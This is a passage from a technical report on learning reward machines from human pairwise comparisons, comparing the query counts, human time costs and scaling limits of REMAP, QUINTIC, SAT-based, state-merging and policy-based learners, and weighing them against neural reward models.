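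REMAP's polynomial limit therefore relies on someone finding the counterexamples, and random words will almost never open a 20-label lock.

The search can be easy if the teacher ranks failures. The simulated teacher that Shah and colleagues used for the Tomita languages preferred failures that took longer to reach a sink. With such a teacher, the learner could compare a word that starts with a against one that starts with b, keep the first label of the preferred word, and repeat this for each position, finding the combination in twenty comparisons. Membership queries don't allow this, because every failure gets the same answer. But the learner has to know that the teacher ranks failures this way, which Shah and colleagues' rule doesn't guarantee.

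### Queries that return a number

Some learners for weighted automata use a third kind of query, a *value query*, which returns the number that the automaton assigns to a whole word. For a reward machine, a value query would return the total reward, rather than the output of one state or the order of two words.

Value queries eliminate the undecided pairs that slow QUINTIC down, because the values of a word with and without its last label determine the last reward. In the earlier coffee and mail example, two value queries, one for coffee and one for coffee followed by mail, would have identified the right set of rewards.

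The counting argument no longer applies, because a single answer can have infinitely many values. *Complexity of Equivalence and Learning for Multiplicity Tree Automata* (2014) uses a different argument for automata that assign numbers to trees. The teacher can choose any number for each weight that earlier answers haven't determined, so the learner needs at least one query per unknown weight. This lower bound is proportional to the automaton's size, whereas the upper bound for the paper's algorithm grows with the square of the size.

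Strong feedback in QUINTIC amounts to one value query for each rejected machine.

### The totals side by side

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* uses a state-merging learner. The table lists the number of comparisons in the smallest samples from which this learner produced the correct garden automaton nine times out of ten. Comparing each of 200 words with half of the others takes about 9,950 comparisons, and comparing each of 700 words with a third of the others takes about 81,550.

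| Method | Target or table | Comparisons | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | Table of 1,000 words | None | 1,000 membership queries, and equivalence queries |
| REMAP, measured curve | Table of 1,000 words | 1,460 | Equivalence queries |
| REMAP with binary search, two or three known classes | Table of 1,000 words | About 1,000 | Equivalence queries |
| QUINTIC | Office and crafting tasks | Up to about 600 | A handful of equivalence queries |
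| QUINTIC | Hardest test machine | Up to about 1,500 | A handful of equivalence queries |
| SAT-based learner | Six-state DFA, two labels | 35 to 219, depending on relative cost | 24 to 32 membership queries, and equivalence queries |
| State merging | Garden, six states, three labels | 9,950 or 81,550 | None |

The rows describe different targets and teachers, so their totals can't be used to rank the methods. For example, the SAT-based learner's total is low because the alphabet is small and because equivalence queries supplied some of the information. The state-merging learner has the highest total, but it is the only one that needs no equivalence queries.

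Much of that total is redundant. By this report's own calculation for the garden, a learner that chooses its comparisons can identify a new word's rank by comparing it once with a word known to have rank B. The new word has rank A if it wins, D if it loses, B if it ties, and C if the two are incomparable.

The published algorithm also needs ties to link words of the same rank, so each word of rank A, C or D needs a second comparison, with a word already known to have that rank. About 400 comparisons would then sort 200 words into the right groups, whereas the random sample used nearly 10,000.

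Studies that fit neural reward functions to human preferences give a rough idea of how many comparisons people will answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per simulated robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. They taught one simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

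At that pace of about four seconds per answer, the 1,460 comparisons on REMAP's curve would take just over an hour and a half, the smaller garden sample 11 hours and the larger one about 90. These are probably underestimates, because the people in that study watched clips of one or two seconds, while an automaton learner may ask about whole episodes. The person answering must also distinguish exact ties from slight preferences. Asking each of REMAP's questions fifteen times to guard against mistaken answers would increase its total to about 24 hours.

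## Whether these methods can leave small test worlds

A useful reward machine would be worth a few hours of comparisons, but the targets in published experiments are small and artificial. In the four main papers on learning automata from comparisons, programs answered every question, and none of the papers reports a test with human participants. The table shows what each learner recovered. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

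| Learner | Domain | States | Labels | Who answered | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMAP | 14 office and crafting tasks | Only in plots | 2ᵏ for k propositions | Program | Not reported |
| QUINTIC | 25 machines, mostly small tests | Not listed | Not listed | Program | Seconds to about 25 minutes |
| SAT-based learner | Limits on consecutive 0s | 3 to 6 | 2 | Program | Not reported |
| SAT-based learner | Remainders of word length | 5 to 40 | 1 | Program | Not reported |
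| State merging | Bee robot's garden | 6 | 3 | Program | 0.05 to 40 seconds |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that REMAP "scales to large automata", but all 14 of their tasks come from two grid worlds. The 40-state machine in the table is a single loop with one label, so it has only 40 transitions, far fewer than the 1,280 in a five-state machine that reads all 256 labels of the office grid. PALS learns game policies rather than reward machines, so it does not extend the table.

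### Twelve propositions make 4,096 labels

Each new proposition can be true or false, which doubles the number of possible labels. REMAP's table needs a row for every label in every state. For a machine with n states and |Σ| labels, the table therefore holds at least n|Σ| + 1 words, and sorting them takes at least n|Σ| comparisons. The last two columns below use this minimum for a five-state machine and assume four seconds per answer, the pace from the backflip experiment.

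| Propositions | Possible labels | Labels if at most one proposition is true | Fewest comparisons, all labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 1,280 | 1.4 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 | 13 | 20,480 | 23 hours |

The easiest remedy is to leave out labels that cannot occur. In the office grid, at most one proposition is true at a time. Twelve such propositions give only 13 labels, which lowers the minimum to 65 comparisons. This doesn't help when the propositions vary independently. For example, a door can be open or closed regardless of whether it is raining, the battery is low, or the robot is carrying coffee.

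For such tasks, a *symbolic* automaton can put a formula on a transition, such as "coffee and not raining", so that one transition covers many labels. REMAP's machines have such formulas only because Hsiung and colleagues simplify the transitions after learning, when the learner has already queried every label. They cite adaptations of L* that learn the formulas directly and note that none of these uses preference queries. Shah and colleagues list symbolic automata as future work.

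Comparisons could support a symbolic learner. Suppose the learner assumes that an empty-handed robot stays in the same machine state whatever happens. Under class comparison, a counterexample shows that a label with seven true propositions changes the state. The learner can set some of the seven to false at a time and ask whether the new word still ties with the counterexample. By binary search, three comparisons find a proposition, say "at the coffee machine", that changes the result when it alone is switched. The method is efficient only if each transition depends on few propositions. It does not show that the other eleven are irrelevant, so the learner needs further counterexamples to discover any that matter.

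### Who supplies the labels

Every learner in the table takes words as input, so the propositions true at each step must be identified first. In a grid world, a lookup table from squares to propositions does this. A robot with a camera needs a detector for each proposition, and its designer has to think of every proposition that the task depends on. If the designer forgets "broke a decoration", a delivery with an accident and one without may produce the same word, in which case no number of comparisons will separate them.

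Two papers by the same group show how much the labelling matters, because it is given in the first and learned in the second. Both infer reward machines from an agent's policy rather than from comparisons. The first, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), assumes that the learner knows the label of every environment state and how likely the agent is to take each action after each sequence of labels up to some length. The agent can see its own machine state, but the learner cannot.

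If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different label sequences, the machine must be in a different state after each sequence. The learner turns each such pair of sequences into a constraint for the SAT solver that searches for the machine's transitions.

The sequences need not be longer than |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. To prove this, Shehab and colleagues run the true machine and the learned one side by side in the environment, which gives at most |S|u² combined states. A longer trajectory must visit some combined state twice, and cutting out the loop doesn't change either machine's final state. Any error that a long trajectory reveals therefore also appears in a short one. For a patrol of four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, the limit is 256 steps, but six steps were enough.

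In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues drop the assumption that the labels are known. They add a true-or-false variable for each pair of environment state and label, so the solver finds which squares share a label at the same time as it finds the transitions. On the patrol task, the solver recovered both the rooms and the machine, and it did so again with differently shaped rooms. The labels it returns are only numbers, so a person has to look at the squares with label 2 to see that it means "room B".

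| Task | Environment states | Machine states | Labels | Labelling | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 4 | Known | 0.8 seconds |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 5 | Known | 2.9 seconds |
| Stack blocks in a set order | 60 | 3 | 4 | Known | 0.6 seconds |
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 4 | 4 | Learned | 40 minutes to 2 hours |
| Pick up and drop off goods | 16 | 3 | 4 | Learned | Not reported |

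Learning the labels thus increased the solving time from less than a second to at least 40 minutes, although part of the increase comes from longer trajectories. Both papers also give each environment state exactly one label, so there can be no more labels than states. This prevents the doubling but does little to help a robot whose states are camera images.

The published version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* covers a robotic arm with continuous states and real data from experiments with mice, in addition to grids and blocks. It is the only paper compared in this section that has data from living subjects. It also extends the theory to a learner that sees only demonstrations.

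### From policies to comparisons

A policy contains far more information than a person could give by comparing trajectories. In the patrol task with unknown labels, the policy on trajectories of up to nine steps supplied about 414 million pairs that had to end in different machine states. Even a sample of these pairs gave the solver much more evidence than any human teacher would.

Under class comparison, though, a strict preference gives the solver the same kind of constraint as a difference in the agent's behaviour. If a teacher prefers one trajectory to another, the two end in states with different outputs, so those states must be different. With few changes, the raw-trajectory encoding could therefore be used to learn labels from strict preferences. Ties would require additional variables for the outputs, since two different states can have the same output.

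Comparisons of total reward fit the encoding less well, because one trajectory can be preferred to another even if both end in the same machine state. The encoding would need the running totals described for return comparisons as well as the unknown labels.

Comparisons can also distinguish outcomes that look the same from a policy's actions. In another block-stacking task from the 2025 paper, a robot has to build two configurations in order without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden configuration, it receives 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot acts at random because its actions no longer affect its reward.

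Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 four-state machines consistent with this behaviour, and a three-state machine, one state smaller than the true one. A person comparing a successful run with one that passed through the forbidden configuration would prefer the successful run. Under class comparison, that answer would rule out every machine in which the two runs end in the same state. A learner could infer most of the structure from demonstrations and use comparisons only for cases like this.

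### Keeping the solver's problem small

More machine states and more data make the solver's search harder. When Shehab and colleagues removed repeated labels from the patrol data, the number of pairs fell from 168,341 to 7,264 and solver time fell from 7.0 to 0.8 seconds. They saved even more time writing out the constraints. This compression only works for tasks in which the time spent at each stage doesn't matter.

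Adding a hallway between the rooms had the opposite effect. The shortest word that reaches the machine's last state grew from ABC to AHBHC, and the learner needed nine-step sequences and 241,435 pairs, even though the machine still had four states and the grid had shrunk from 16 squares to nine. Inferring a small reward machine can therefore require a lot of data if the relevant events are far apart.

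Choosing the data carefully reduces this burden. In the raw-trajectory version of the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues start with the policy on six-step trajectories, which leaves 1,152 candidate solutions. The learner samples 100 or 200 of them and looks for a pair of trajectories that lead to the same machine state in half of the sampled candidates and to different states in the other half. If the agent acts differently after the two trajectories, the learner can rule out about half the candidates. The learner checks up to 250 such pairs, then lengthens the trajectories by one step and repeats.

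With 200 candidates in the sample, 96.6% of 30 runs reached the correct solutions by 13 steps, compared with 83.3% with 100 candidates. Randomly chosen pairs still left 378 candidates on average. Selecting pairs carefully also reduced the memory needed for them from 24.8 gigabytes to 0.15, and total computing time from about two hours to one. The solver took about 40 minutes of that hour, and 39 of those went into the initial six-step problem, which selection does little to speed up.

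Shehab and colleagues note that similar methods already work in preference-based reward learning, so a comparison-based automaton learner could readily adopt this one. Going from six steps to 13 required at most 1,750 pairs, which would take a person about two hours to compare at four seconds each. The person would also have to make up for the initial policy, which covered 6,895 trajectories. Shah and colleagues' learner chooses questions by a similar principle but considers only two candidates at a time. The improvement from 100 candidates to 200 suggests that it might need fewer questions with a larger sample.

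### Comparing things that never happen

Table-based learners also take up a person's time with queries about impossible situations, such as REMAP's queries about events after an episode has ended. The binary search over propositions would add more of these queries.

A program could intercept these questions and place every impossible word in a separate lowest class, so that the person judges only real trajectories. However, the learned machine would then have to track which labels the environment can produce next, as well as progress on the task, and might need many more states.

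The better answer is to require the machine to be right only about words that can occur in the environment. The two policy papers do this by looking for a machine that explains the agent's behaviour in a given environment. The active learner also searches only for trajectories that the environment allows, and both trajectories in a pair end in the same environment state. This shared end state would also help a human teacher, because the two episodes would differ only in how they got there.

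A solver can leave the unasked cases open, whereas an L*-style table must have every cell filled. Solver-based learners are therefore better suited to learning from people, but they lack REMAP's polynomial limit on the number of questions and may return a machine that fails in a different building. Moeller and colleagues, whom Shah and colleagues cite, have studied a compromise in which the learner doesn't need to be able to ask every membership query.

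### Language models as helpers

A pre-trained model could take over three of these tasks: detecting propositions, proposing a machine and answering comparisons. Shehab and colleagues suggest using such models to detect propositions, as a way to learn labels from perceptual data, but they did not test the idea.

Small detection errors add up because the detector must classify every proposition as true or false at every step. With 12 propositions, a 20-step trajectory requires 240 classifications. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole word is correct only 9% of the time. Many of the errors would do no harm, since most propositions are irrelevant in most machine states, but the learner cannot tell which errors are harmless until it knows the machine.

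Having a language model propose a machine is less risky because the learner can test the proposal. The model could turn "bring the coffee to the office without breaking anything" into a small machine with formulas on its transitions. This would narrow the alphabet, since the instruction mentions only a few of the propositions. The person would then compare trajectories to find mistakes instead of helping to build a table from scratch. The main danger is that a plausible machine omits a rare penalty and rollouts may never expose the omission.

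If a language model answered the comparisons, neither the 20,480 questions nor the impossible words would still be an obstacle. But the learner would recover the model's ranking, which may differ from the user's, and majority voting would not correct mistakes that the model repeats.

The user could audit a random sample of the answers. If 300 of them contain no mistake, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. That may not be low enough, since Ye and colleagues' learner became more accurate than its teacher only when the error rate was below about 0.25%. Ruling out a rate above 0.25% takes about 1,200 answers without a mistake. By then the user has answered almost as many comparisons as it takes to learn a small reward machine.

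### Why small machines may be enough

The number of machine states need not grow with the environment or the length of the task. The patrol machine has four states however many circuits the agent makes and however large the rooms are. A designer could learn the machine in a small mock-up and use it in a full-sized building if the detectors output the same propositions in both. Zhou and Li's machines transferred to larger environments in this way, though an engineer had drawn the machines' diagrams.

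Small machines also allow exact checks. Hsiung and colleagues used a variant of the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm to test whether a learned machine and the true one agree on every word. The same algorithm could compare machines learned from two different people and, if the machines disagree, produce a word on which they differ, giving the two people a specific case to discuss. Large neural networks can in practice be compared only on samples.

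Reading a machine takes more skill than running such a check. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hurley and colleagues to support their point that writing formal specifications is hard for non-experts. Non-experts might also struggle to read a four-state machine whose transitions carry long formulas over 12 propositions. Showing people example trajectories for each transition would probably be more useful than showing the formulas.

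### Why neural reward models may still win

A neural reward model can take raw observations as input, so nobody has to define propositions or build detectors. It also tolerates contradictory answers, whereas a single false tie can stop REMAP.

Neural models have also been tested with human teachers, while automaton learners have not. Christiano and colleagues used a number of comparisons of the same order of magnitude as the automaton learners did, but theirs came from people, whose judgments can be inconsistent.

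This advantage is smaller when the reward depends on the past. A network that scores only the current observation has the same problem as any Markovian reward. A network that reads the whole history avoids this problem, but it has to learn from the comparisons what to remember, and what it learns is hard to check. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* adds that most methods of this kind cannot represent incomparable outcomes.

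A designer can also combine the two approaches, as Alinejad and colleagues did with a hand-written automaton and a learned reward. The automaton tracks the task's stages, and the learned reward handles details that no proposition describes, such as how smoothly the robot moves. The designer then needs detectors only for the events that separate one stage from the next.

None of the four papers on learning automata from comparisons tests its learner against a neural reward model. A fair test would give both the same few hundred human preferences about a task with several stages, then train an agent on each learned reward and test it in a larger environment. The automaton learner's score should include its detectors' errors, because the neural model doesn't need detectors.
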